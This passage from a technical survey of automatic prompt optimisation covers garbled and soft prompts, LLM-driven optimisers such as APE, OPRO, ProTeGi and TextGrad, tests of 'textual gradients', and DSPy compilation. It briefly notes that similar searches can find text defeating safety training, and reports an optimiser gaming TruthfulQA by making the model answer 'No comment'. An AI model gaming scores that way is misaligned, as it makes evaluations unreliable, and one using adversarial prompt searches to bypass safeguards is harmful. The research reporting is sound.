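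On another task, GPT-2 XL had to reverse the sentiment of a review while keeping its content. The three learned prompts scored 62.8, 62.6 and 58.9 on a combined measure of meaning, sentiment and grammar. The best of three hand-written prompts did about as well, at 62.3, while the other two scored 50.5 and 47.4. When Deng and colleagues restricted the search to tokens that would plausibly follow one another in English, the search produced five-token prompts like "I love my life (", which scored only 46 to 47. Readable prompts can still work well, since the hand-written prompt that scored 62.3 was readable. But that prompt was much longer, and it is hard to explain a task in five tokens of good English.

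### Vectors that no token matches

A third approach drops the requirement that the prompt consist of tokens. Since the model turns every token into a vector, researchers can feed it vectors directly and adjust their numbers by gradient descent, in small steps that lower the loss. They call the result a soft or continuous prompt. In the 2023 comparison by Rakotonirina and colleagues, soft prompts averaged 43.4% on the fact test, compared with 32.6% for AutoPrompt.

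One can turn a soft prompt into text by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. For BERT, this lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 1.2%. When the search started from the embeddings of real tokens, the nearest tokens at the end were always the ones it had started from. When it started from random numbers, the nearest tokens were the same for several different kinds of fact. In 2021 Khashabi and colleagues had shown more generally that, for any chosen token, some soft prompt works well and has that token as its nearest neighbour. One can therefore learn very little about what a soft prompt does from its nearest tokens.

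### What the unreadable prompts do

It is possible that these prompts work through quirks that have nothing to do with language. To study this, one can look for a garbled prompt that does the same thing as a readable one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took a prompt $p^*$, drew 100 answers from a model, and used a relative of AutoPrompt's search to find another prompt $p$ that made those answers as probable as possible. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

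$$d_{KL}(p^* \| p) = E_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\right]$$

where $d$ is an answer to the original prompt. It is 0 if both prompts give every answer the same probability.

For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found a string that starts with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "of stars efect". Its divergence from the original was 4.4, which means that a typical answer to the original was about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt. GPT-4, shown the same 100 answers, guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 and made a typical answer about 12 million times less probable. Divergence measures whether the model would give the same answers word for word, so GPT-4's question could score worse and still produce an equally good explanation that starts differently.

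Much of the success also depended on a readable starting point. The search produced a closer match than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases when it started from that guess, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, an open model, produce a particular ending to a sentence. They then removed or replaced tokens in 208 successful prompts to see whether the ending changed. About a fifth of the tokens could be removed without changing it. The last token was almost always essential, and it usually led naturally into the ending, as when a garbled prompt ended in "they" and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues".

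Some of the other tokens were fillers that dozens or hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others worked like keywords, and only tokens with a related meaning could take their place, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the ending from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Such neat changes were rare, but they show that the model got some meaning from individual tokens.

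The researchers got similar results when they ran the same tests on ordinary text from Wikipedia, where they could remove 61% of the tokens on average without changing the ending. These passages were sentence fragments of about 39 tokens with endings of about eight, so much of the earlier text may not have mattered. Still, the result suggests that the search exploits tendencies the models already have with ordinary text, such as relying heavily on the last token and a few keywords.

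The evidence is mixed on how fragile the garbled prompts are. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with a marker for an unknown word and found that this generally disturbed the garbled prompts more than the readable ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 ordinary tokens in each position and found harmless replacements for 76% of the tokens. The marker is a strange input, which may explain part of the difference. Shuffling the tokens did less damage to the garbled prompts than to the readable ones on Pythia, but more on Mistral 7B.

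### Reading through the noise

If garbled prompts retain meaning, models should be able to answer questions about them. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used 100 easy mathematics problems and short texts about things that don't exist, which a model could not answer questions about from memory. They shuffled the words of each text and inserted exclamation marks, then searched for token swaps that made it easier for two small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, to recover the original. The questions stayed in plain English. The table shows the share of correct answers from models that were not used in the search.

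| Model and test | Original text | Shuffled text | Garbled text after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, invented facts | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average of five models, invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Average of five models, mathematics | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled text is the important comparison because it keeps many of the original words. It accounts for much of the performance on the invented facts, where the scorer only looked for a keyword. The search added another 26 or 27 points on average on both tests, so it must have restored some information about how the words fit together. The mathematics scores show that a good deal was still missing. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest, which fits what Rakotonirina and colleagues found by removing and replacing tokens.

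*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) compared readable prompts with their garbled counterparts in 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights. The garbled prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training text. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy from a few of the values in the model's hidden state. Setting the values that best distinguished them to zero disrupted the readable prompts about as much as the garbled ones in most layers. The garbled prompts therefore did not seem to depend on a separate mechanism, although *Unnatural language processing* had suggested that models develop a distinct pathway for such input.

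They also converted the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the models with chat training, the predictions for the two prompts were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. They agreed at the end partly because only pairs of prompts that led to similar outputs were kept. The divergence in the middle is more informative, since it shows that a model can process two prompts differently and still reach much the same answer.

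### Conflicting results on transfer

Deng and colleagues found that many of the garbled prompts they learned on one model also worked on others, where they should have failed if they worked by exploiting one model's quirks. They learned two-token prompts for SST-2 on each of seven versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, then tested each model's prompts on all seven. RoBERTa-large scored 90.7% with its own prompts, 89.9% with those from the smaller RoBERTa-base and 90.5% with those from GPT-2 medium, a model of a different type. But GPT-2 large scored only 59.8% with prompts from the smallest RoBERTa, when guessing would get about 50%.

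Rakotonirina and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about AutoPrompt's prompts for retrieving facts. Prompts learned on BERT-base scored 50.1% on that model but averaged 26.9% across all 15 models, which is no better than always giving the most common answer. They scored 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2.

The two sets of results are closer than they look when measured as gains over hand-written prompts. The learned prompts gained 15.3 points on BERT-base. On the other 14 models they averaged 25.2%, against 21.1% for the hand-written prompts, a gain of about 4 points. In Deng and colleagues' test, RoBERTa-large gained 7.9 points from its own prompts and an average of 3.0 from those of the other six models. In both cases, the transferred prompts still beat the hand-written ones on average, but lost more than half of their advantage.

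Differences between the tasks probably explain some of what remains. A word like "Absolutely" can help any model judge a review, while each kind of fact needs its own prompt with more specific content. AutoPrompt also joined pieces of words into strings like "slalomgraphers", which another model's tokeniser may split differently. Rakotonirina and colleagues improved transfer by having BERT-base propose tokens and T5-large choose among them. The average over the 15 models rose to 29.5%, while the score on BERT-base fell to 41.1%. The new prompts contained more real words. Prompts made by pairing BERT-base with GPT-2 medium did too, but they transferred no better than those made with BERT-base alone, so real words are not enough to make a prompt transfer well.

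Garbled twins of readable prompts have transferred to much stronger models. Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins optimised on Vicuna 7B, ran them on other models, and had GPT-4 judge whether each response answered the original prompt. On Vicuna, 71 got the top rating, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. A strong model may be good at guessing what a badly misspelt request means, which would explain these results even if the models share no quirks. There was no score for the readable originals, so it isn't clear how much the garbling lowered the ratings.

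The studies disagree about size as well. In Deng and colleagues' tests, prompts from smaller models often worked well on larger ones, while those from larger models did worse on smaller ones. Melamed and colleagues found the reverse within the Pythia family. They measured how closely a twin reproduced the original prompt's answers, which is a different thing from accuracy on a task, so both findings could be right. (Readable prompts can also lose their advantage on a new model, as the chess prompts did.)

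### Why the search moved to readable prompts

AutoPrompt needs access to a model's weights to calculate gradients, which rules out most commercial models. RLPrompt needs only the model's output, but a lot of it. For five-token prompts, Deng and colleagues trained for 12,000 steps with 16 prompts per step. Scoring those 192,000 prompts on the 32 training examples of a two-class task takes more than 6 million answers. This took about four hours on one graphics card with RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, but would be very expensive with a commercial model that charges by the token. The reward also requires the probability of each label, which not every service provides.

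Gradient searches are slow even on small open models. Rakotonirina and colleagues used about 600 hours of graphics-card time to produce 2,473 prompts for a model with 1.4 billion weights. By 2024 they considered the original aim, finding better prompts for ordinary tasks, "somewhat obsolete", because models had become much better at following plain language. Researchers still study these searches partly because similar ones can find text that defeats a model's safety training.

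*Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) describes a move, for ordinary tasks, to methods that need no gradients and often use a language model to write the candidate prompts. The model rarely writes gibberish, so the search covers far fewer strings, and a person can read and correct the winning prompt.

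## Using a language model to rewrite the prompt

Optimisers that use a language model to write prompts all repeat the same few steps. For the online shop, a program would run the starting prompt on some labelled messages and score the answers. It would then send the prompt and some record of the results to a proposer model and ask for new versions. It would score those too, keep the best and repeat the process from there until it reached a fixed number of rounds or the score stopped rising. One model can serve as both proposer and task model, and most of these methods change neither model's weights.

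The best-known optimisers differ mainly in what they show the proposer.

| Optimiser | What the proposer sees | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| APE | Inputs with their right outputs | An instruction that would explain them |
| OPRO | Earlier prompts with their scores, and a few examples | A prompt that would score higher |
| ProTeGi | One prompt and some of its mistakes | A criticism, then a corrected prompt |
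| TextGrad | A prompt, the answers and criticism of the answers | Criticism of the prompt, then a corrected prompt |
| EvoPrompt | Two existing prompts | A mixture of them with some changes |
| Promptbreeder | An existing prompt and an instruction for changing it | A changed prompt |

### Guessing the instruction from examples

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) does not need a starting prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) gave the proposer a few inputs with the correct outputs and had it write an instruction that could connect them. Given five of the shop's messages with their labels, it might write "Say which department should deal with the complaint". By default, the program collects 50 candidates, tests them on training examples and returns the one that scores highest.

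On 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals, the instructions APE chose scored 0.81 on average and those written by people scored 0.75. These averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results. The tests used OpenAI's InstructGPT models from 2022. The comparison favours APE because it picked the best of 50 instructions by score, while people had checked the human ones only for correctness. Zhou and colleagues also tried several rounds of asking for variations on the best instructions. This improved the pool as a whole, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so they left the step out by default.

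This kind of search can also find instructions that score well without getting the model to do the task. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, some of the instructions it found raised the share of true answers by making the model reply "No comment".

### A history of scored prompts

In OPRO, the proposer is given earlier prompts with their scores. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a study of smaller models in this role, prints part of such a history for school mathematics, in which "The solution to this involves" scores 37, an empty instruction 40, "The answer is" 51 and "Let's solve the problem" 72. A model that continues the pattern might write another phrase that starts with "Let's".

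The method comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. They gave the proposer the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and three randomly chosen training examples. The proposer wrote eight new instructions at each step, and a run usually lasted 200 steps. The search did worse when they left out the scores or reversed the order. Replacing the random examples with ones that earlier instructions had got wrong made little difference.

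The best-known result in "Large Language Models as Optimizers" is for PaLM 2-L, a Google model without chat training, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. The prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." and 34.0% with no instruction. An earlier method, APE, had produced the prompt "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be ..." for InstructGPT. It beat "Let's think step by step." by 2.3 points on that model, but on PaLM 2-L it scored 58.8%, 13 points lower than "Let's think step by step."

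Scores could differ even more between instructions with nearly the same meaning. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%, 22 points below "Let's think step by step." That gap is far too large to be chance on so many problems. But Yang and colleagues placed these sentences at the start of PaLM 2-L's answer, so the model was continuing them rather than following them as instructions. With text-bison, a Google model trained to follow instructions, they put the sentence before or after the question, and it mattered less. The best sentence found scored 68.5%, APE's scored 65.6%, and using no instruction scored 56.8%. For both models, Yang and colleagues report the instruction with the highest test score, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. Training scores were often 5 to 20 points above test scores.

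Yang and colleagues found repeated rounds more useful than Zhou and colleagues did. When they asked for 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test set. Within six steps of eight instructions each, OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. The two findings may both be right, because APE's later rounds only asked for variations on a good instruction, while OPRO shows the proposer many earlier instructions, good and bad, to compare.

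### Written criticism as a "gradient"

A person who edits a prompt usually looks at its mistakes first. ProTeGi automates this, and Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, describe it by analogy with gradient descent. In place of a gradient, the proposer writes a criticism of the prompt, and it then edits the prompt to remove the fault. With the settings from their experiments, the procedure is:

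```
beam = [starting prompt]
repeat for 6 rounds:
    candidates = []
    for each prompt in beam:
        run it on a random batch of training examples
        take its errors in groups of 4
        for each group:
            ask the proposer for 4 reasons why the prompt failed
            for each reason:
                ask for a new prompt that fixes the problem
                ask for 2 paraphrases of the new prompt
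        add 8 of the new prompts, drawn at random, to candidates
    beam = the 4 candidates with the best estimated scores
return the best prompt in beam
```

One of their tasks was to spot lies in political statements. Under the starting prompt, the model had to decide from the context whether a statement "is a lie (Yes) or not (No)". The model answered "No" for a Texas senator's claim that small businesses were closing in record numbers, which is labelled a lie in the dataset. The proposer criticised the prompt for ignoring the speaker's possible biases or agenda, and wrote a new one for deciding whether the statement was "true (Yes) or false (No)", given the context, the sources and the speaker's biases.

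The rewrite deals with the criticism, but it also swaps the meanings of "Yes" and "No". A model that followed it perfectly would get every statement wrong. Only the scoring step can catch this, and scoring every candidate on every example is expensive. ProTeGi therefore treats the choice as a bandit problem, as FormatSpread does, but with a different rule. It next tests the candidate with the highest value of

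$$\hat{s}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the candidate's score so far, $n_i$ the number of examples it has answered, $t$ the number of the current test and $c$ a constant, which Pryzant and colleagues set to 2. The square root is a bonus for candidates with few tests. Suppose that the eighth test is due and the candidates stand as follows.

| New prompt | Right so far | Score | Bonus | Total |
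|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true (Yes) or false (No)", with biases | 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| "a lie (Yes) or not (No)", with biases | 18 of 30 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| "untrue (Yes) or true (No)", with biases | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.19 |

The "untrue" version gets the next test because it has had fewer tests than the "lie" version, although its score is lower. The version with the swapped labels will get few more tests. With a budget of 50 examples per prompt, this rule led to a final score of 0.66 on the lie task, compared with 0.61 when every candidate got the same number of tests.

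Other criticisms did not lead to useful changes. A prompt for detecting attempts to make an AI system break its rules had missed a question about how abusers groom children. The proposer rewrote the prompt to detect questions about grooming, which is a different task. For hate speech, the criticism was that sarcasm might be hard to recognise, but the new prompt didn't mention sarcasm and asked whether the text targeted people for their religion, gender or other characteristics. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that this prompt came from the proposer's existing knowledge of hate speech rather than from the criticism.

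In tests on four tasks, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by an average of 15.3%, but it beat a search that only paraphrased prompts by just 3.9%. Paraphrasing and testing would therefore have produced most of the gain without any criticism of the prompt. In a repeat with 12 runs per method, ProTeGi's accuracy was 5 points higher than paraphrasing's for detecting rule-breaking attempts and 1 or 2 points higher for the other three tasks. Test scores peaked after about three rounds.

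TextGrad extends the analogy to chains of model calls. In the simplest case, one call turns a prompt and a question into an answer, and another evaluates the answer. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, pass criticism back along the chain in the order in which backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, works through a neural network. The proposer first explains how the answer could be better, and this text goes into a further request about the prompt:

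$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{prompt}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\left(\text{prompt},\ \text{answer},\ \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{answer}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the evaluation, each "derivative" is a paragraph of criticism, and $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ is a call asking the model how to improve the prompt given that criticism. A final call rewrites the prompt. If several questions used the same prompt, the program joins their criticisms end to end, where calculus would add numbers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradients a metaphor. In calculus, a small enough step against the gradient is sure to reduce the error, but rewriting a prompt carries no such guarantee, and there is no clear way to make the step smaller.

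In one of their examples, accuracy on counting questions rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The starting prompt told the model to think step by step and gave a format for the last line. The new one told it to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and check the total. The proposer could have produced this general counting procedure without information about which answers were wrong.

### Mutation and crossover

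Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts and create new ones from those that score well. Suppose two of the shop's prompts are "Sort the customer's message" and "Decide which team should handle this". A crossover could combine them into "Decide which team should handle the customer's message", and a mutation might add "Read to the end before you answer". EvoPrompt uses a language model for both steps. One version asks the model for a crossover and then a mutation, while another first asks it to identify where two prompts differ. Promptbreeder also mutates the instructions that tell the model how to mutate a prompt.

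The model that proposes new prompts in EvoPrompt is given neither scores nor examples of the task, so only selection provides information about what works. Yang and colleagues compared EvoPrompt with OPRO on GSM8K, starting from "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer.", and both versions of EvoPrompt lowered the scores. On another task, judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, the starting prompts named the task and one version found better prompts. The comparison comes from OPRO's inventors, but it is reasonable to think that a model can do little to improve "Here is the answer." when it has never been shown the task.

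### The same optimisers on a newer model

These scores all come from models that are now years out of date, and each paper used its own tasks. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran three of the optimisers using DeepSeek-R1 to propose prompts and DeepSeek-V3 to do the tasks, allowing each optimiser about 300 new prompts. They also tested their own method, GRACE, which shows DeepSeek-R1 both successes and failures and has it write a shorter prompt when the search stalls. The table gives average scores in percent.

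| Prompt | Five BIG-bench Hard tasks | Three biomedical tasks | Three general language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 77.5 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Starting prompt with demonstrations | 72.7 | 69.7 | 82.6 |
| EvoPrompt | 81.2 | 75.2 | 89.0 |
| OPRO | 85.5 | 75.8 | 90.1 |
| ProTeGi | 88.1 | 75.6 | 93.9 |
| GRACE | 94.1 | 82.0 | 96.6 |

Optimisers that show the proposer more information did better on the reasoning and general language tasks, but EvoPrompt, OPRO and ProTeGi scored within a point of one another on the biomedical tasks. On one of those, ProTeGi's prompt scored 67.5%, below the starting prompt's 72.5%. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues have an interest in GRACE's success and report the best test result among the prompts that did best in validation. On one task where they tracked the search step by step, the methods that learn from mistakes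 made most of their progress in the first two or three steps.

### Testing the gradient idea

Criticism can improve a prompt without working like a gradient. Numerical gradients depend on the labels of the training examples, so wrong labels send the search in the wrong direction. Many passes over a small training set also make a model fit those examples increasingly closely, even when the labels are wrong. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (December 2025), Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested whether written criticism has the same effects.

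They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout, with GPQA Diamond and two tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to BIG-bench Hard. In Web of Lies, the model must work out whether three characters are telling the truth, and for some characters the right answer is "unknown". Multistep Arithmetic uses invented operators. Each run started from a plain prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and went through 30 training questions in ten batches of three. After each batch, in the three-call version, the model criticised the answers, then criticised the prompt, and then wrote a new prompt. In the one-call version, it wrote the new prompt directly from the marked answers.

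In unvalidated runs, the new prompt always replaced the old one. In validated runs, the proposer wrote three new prompts, and the best of them replaced the old one only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions. Melcer and colleagues did 30 runs of each unvalidated setting but only five of each validated setting, which used far more tokens. Even so, the experiments cost about $42,500 at list prices.

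They produced wrong labels by moving the right answer to the next option on GPQA, drawing a random answer for Web of Lies, and adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 to each arithmetic result. In other runs, the proposer saw no right answers. For the unvalidated runs, the table gives p-values for a drop in test accuracy compared with runs that used correct labels.

| Labels and version | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
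|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, three calls | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Wrong labels, one call | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| No labels, three calls | 0.95 | under 0.001 | 0.06 |
| No labels, one call | 0.87 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

Melcer and colleagues made four comparisons per task, so they required a p-value below 0.0125. Wrong labels never lowered accuracy significantly, and missing labels did so only on Web of Lies. The number of calls also had little effect. Three calls did better than one on Web of Lies (p = 0.004), while one call did better on arithmetic, though that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.030, with a threshold of 0.025).

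A non-significant result doesn't prove that wrong labels are harmless. With 30 runs per setting, the test had a 79% chance of detecting a real drop of 0.8 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from run to run. The unvalidated results therefore make a large drop unlikely on any of the three tasks, but the test could have missed a smaller one.

With five runs per setting, the test's power was only 12%. The test compares the observed difference with the differences produced by all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five. For a p-value below 0.0125, the observed division has to be among the three most extreme, so nearly every run with correct labels would have to score higher than nearly every run with wrong ones. The validated runs also showed no significant drop, but they probably would have shown none even if wrong labels did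 real damage. They also kept correct labels in the validation set, which could have screened out bad prompts. In a further comparison, making the validation labels wrong as well lowered accuracy on arithmetic with the three-call version (p = 0.024).

### What the rewrites changed

Melcer and colleagues' explanation is that the rewrites mostly improve the answer's format and general approach. A new prompt may tell the model to reason step by step, to be brief enough to avoid the 5,000-token limit, or not to give up too soon. To see that such advice is needed, the proposer needs the model's outputs but not the right answers. Similarly, Min and colleagues found that random labels in demonstrations did little harm.

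Runs without training data partly support this reading. Asking the proposer to improve the prompt's quality and accuracy raised scores on GPQA and arithmetic, while asking it only to rephrase the prompt did not help on any task. On Web of Lies, the request for improvement seems to have lowered the score, and prompts based on the model's answers did much better. The answers therefore contain information that the proposer can use, even when the labels are wrong. The Web of Lies results also suggest why leaving out the labels could be worse than using random ones. The model answers "unknown" too often, and a random label will usually contradict that answer.

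Another possible explanation for why wrong labels do no harm is that a capable proposer detects that some of them are wrong and ignores them. This would also be unlike a gradient, but it would depend on the proposer's ability to judge the labels, so a weaker proposer might be misled by them.

Training for longer produced no sign of overfitting. Over 100 batches, or ten passes through the 30 questions, accuracy on the training questions was about the same after the last pass as after the first, and prompts trained on wrong labels did not lead the model to reproduce those labels. Yang and colleagues had seen training scores climb for more than 100 steps with OPRO. Melcer and colleagues suggest that older models made small changes at each step, while newer ones write a fairly complex prompt straight away. The two searches also chose prompts differently. OPRO picked from up to 1,600 candidates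 by training score, which can raise those scores through luck alone.

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies shows that false advice can improve accuracy. It came from a set of runs in which a second model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. The second model wrongly judged that three characters were all telling the truth, when the status of one of them could not be determined. The criticism turned this mistake into a general rule, and the final prompt included the line "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections one at a time and found that only the section with this rule affected accuracy.

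The rule is false, but it helps because "unknown" is rarely the right answer and the model is usually wrong when it answers "unknown". When the proposer was given the correct labels, it had to allow for "unknown" and wrote milder advice, which the model often followed only in part. The false rule's advantage depends on the mix of answers in the test, and it would lower accuracy on puzzles where "unknown" was often right.

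A further experiment on the same task compared 40 new runs without validation to 15 runs of each validated setting. Checking a single new prompt against the old one did not significantly improve results (p = 0.44), but choosing among five did (p = 0.001). Validation therefore seems to have helped more by giving more chances to find a good prompt than by rejecting bad ones. The results all come from one model and three tasks, and Melcer and colleagues expect that newer models will need new tests.

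### Why some tasks respond and others do not

If rewriting mostly fixes format and approach, it should help most where these determine the score. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared results on IFBench, which checks whether a reply obeys exact rules about its form, and on the AIME mathematics competition. They used Qwen3-4B both to propose prompts and to answer them and, unlike the other methods here, trained the proposer's weights so that its prompts would earn high scores. Accuracy rose on IFBench but stayed flat on AIME. GEPA, an optimiser that also works from written feedback, showed the same pattern.

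Their explanation separates real differences between prompts from noise. Let $N$ prompts each produce $M$ answers to one question, and let $p_n$ be the true chance that prompt $n$ gets it right. The expected variance of the observed scores is

$$V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{prompts}}, \qquad V_{\text{answers}} = \frac{N-1}{N^2 M}\sum_{n} p_n(1-p_n), \qquad V_{\text{prompts}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(p_n-\bar{p})^2$$

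where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_n$. $V_{\text{answers}}$ comes from the randomness of the answers, so a search can learn only from $V_{\text{prompts}}$, the part that comes from real differences between the prompts. With 16 prompts and 128 answers to each question, this was the larger part on IFBench and the smaller part on AIME. During the search itself, each prompt got only one or two answers per question. With 30 questions and two answers to each, random sampling alone can give a prompt's score a standard deviation of up to 6.5 points, enough to hide most differences in quality.

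Adding more AIME questions reduced the noise but also shrank the differences between prompts, because a prompt that helped with one question often hurt with another. Gao and colleagues got better results by training on only the two questions where the prompts differed most. The prompt they found also helped on other reasoning tests, so it did not just contain the answers to those two questions.

### Which edits went with gains

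In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (May 2026), Gong and Wen looked at individual edits instead of whole searches. They analysed about 20,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from optimisation logs, along with the change in accuracy from the first prompt to the second. The main analysis covers the 2,095 pairs from DSPy's optimiser MIPROv2, on five task models and 11 benchmarks. They used the other 17,708 pairs, from TextGrad and GEPA, only as a rough check on the direction of the results.

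GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant text. Gong and Wen also searched the added text for phrases such as "make sure to" and "briefly". For each feature they compared edits that increased it with edits that didn't. Since optimisers don't choose their edits at random, they gave each pair a weight:

$$w = \frac{\bar{P}}{e(X)} \ \text{with the feature}, \qquad w = \frac{1-\bar{P}}{1-e(X)} \ \text{without it}$$

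Here $\bar{P}$ is the overall share of edits with the feature, and $e(X)$ is the estimated probability of such an edit given the state $X$ of the earlier prompt, including its length and how much room for improvement it had. If optimisers mostly add "make sure to" to short prompts, short prompts with that addition get less weight and long ones get more. After weighting, the edits with and without the feature resemble each other in everything that $X$ records.

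Four differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Edit | Tasks | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant text | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| More advice to monitor one's own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 points |
| Added "make sure to", "do not" and the like | School mathematics | −10.3 points |
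| Added "concisely", "briefly" and the like | True-or-false expressions and coin flips | −8.3 points |

The brevity result makes sense, since a model told to be brief may skip steps it needs, and the effect had the same direction on both logic benchmarks. The other three results are weaker than they look. The paper's conclusion says that all four involve at least two benchmarks, but its appendix shows that both results on last letters come from that benchmark alone. Greater prompt length was associated with a gain of 9.7 points on that task, even though Gong and Wen treat length as a stand-in for irrelevant text. The mathematics result comes mostly from MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K. Initial accuracy averaged 97% across these two benchmarks, so edits had far more room to lower it than to raise it.

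Even a consistent association would not show that the edit caused the change. Optimisers may add "make sure to" when a prompt is already doing badly, and the weights can correct only for what the logs record about the earlier prompt. In addition, in 24% of the pairs the same edit added both this kind of instruction and a request for step-by-step reasoning, so their effects are hard to separate.

An experiment avoids these problems by adding the same text to each prompt and changing nothing else. Gong and Wen did this on a very small scale, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 25 questions from GSM8K. In the logs, requests for step-by-step reasoning were associated with slightly worse results in mathematics, but the difference was not significant. In the experiment, adding such a request along with a fixed answer format raised accuracy from 28% to 60% (p = 0.027). The experiment used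 a different model that was much weaker at mathematics, and the format may explain part of the gain, but a designer relying on the logs would have advised against the change.

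## Optimising prompts in multi-step programs and agents

Many products chain several model calls, so they have more than one prompt to improve. Suppose the online shop wants to answer its messages as well as sort them. One prompt turns the message into a search query, a search tool looks up the shop's policies, and a second prompt writes a reply from the results. The shop has labels only for the final reply. If a reply is wrong, the first prompt may have produced a bad query, or the model may have misread the right policy when following the second prompt. A better query may also not improve the reply until someone fixes the second prompt.

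For a program $\Phi$ with $k$ prompts, the optimiser tries to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mu\big(\Phi(x;\,p_1,\ldots,p_k),\,y\big)$$

where the scorer $\mu$ compares the program's last output with the label $y$. Nothing in this formula measures $p_1$ alone. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, call working out which prompt deserves the credit the credit assignment problem. Trying everything is no solution. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations to choose from at each step, a two-step program has about 105,000 versions and a four-step program about 11 billion.

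### Compiling a program into prompts

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, proposed leaving the prompt text out of the program. The developer declares what goes into each step and what comes out, and the software writes the prompts. The shop's program might look like this:

```
class Reply(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.write_query = dspy.ChainOfThought("message -> search_query")
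        self.search = dspy.Retrieve(k=3)
        self.write_reply = dspy.ChainOfThought("message, policies -> reply")

    def forward(self, message):
        query = self.write_query(message=message).search_query
        policies = self.search(query).passages
        return self.write_reply(message=message, policies=policies)
```

The text in quotation marks is a signature. DSPy expands the names in it into instructions, and `ChainOfThought` adds a field in which the model reasons before it answers. To compile the program, the developer passes it to an optimiser along with training examples and a scorer, and the optimiser returns the same program with new prompts. One reason for working this way, according to DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, is that wording that suits today's model can stop working when the provider updates the model. If that happened, the shop could compile the program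 again without changing its code.

The original optimisers mostly looked for demonstrations, which are hard to find when nobody has labelled the intermediate steps. DSPy creates them by bootstrapping. It runs the program on training examples, keeps the runs whose final output scores well, and uses each step's input and output in those runs as a worked example of that step, so the shop never has to label a search query. The method assumes that a good reply came from good intermediate steps, which can be false if the search was useless and the model could answer without it.

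On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 did about as well with automatically bootstrapped demonstrations (72.9%) as with human-written reasoning (72.4%). On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles, a program that searched twice scored 39.6% with bootstrapped demonstrations and 31.2% with randomly chosen labelled examples.

### MIPROv2

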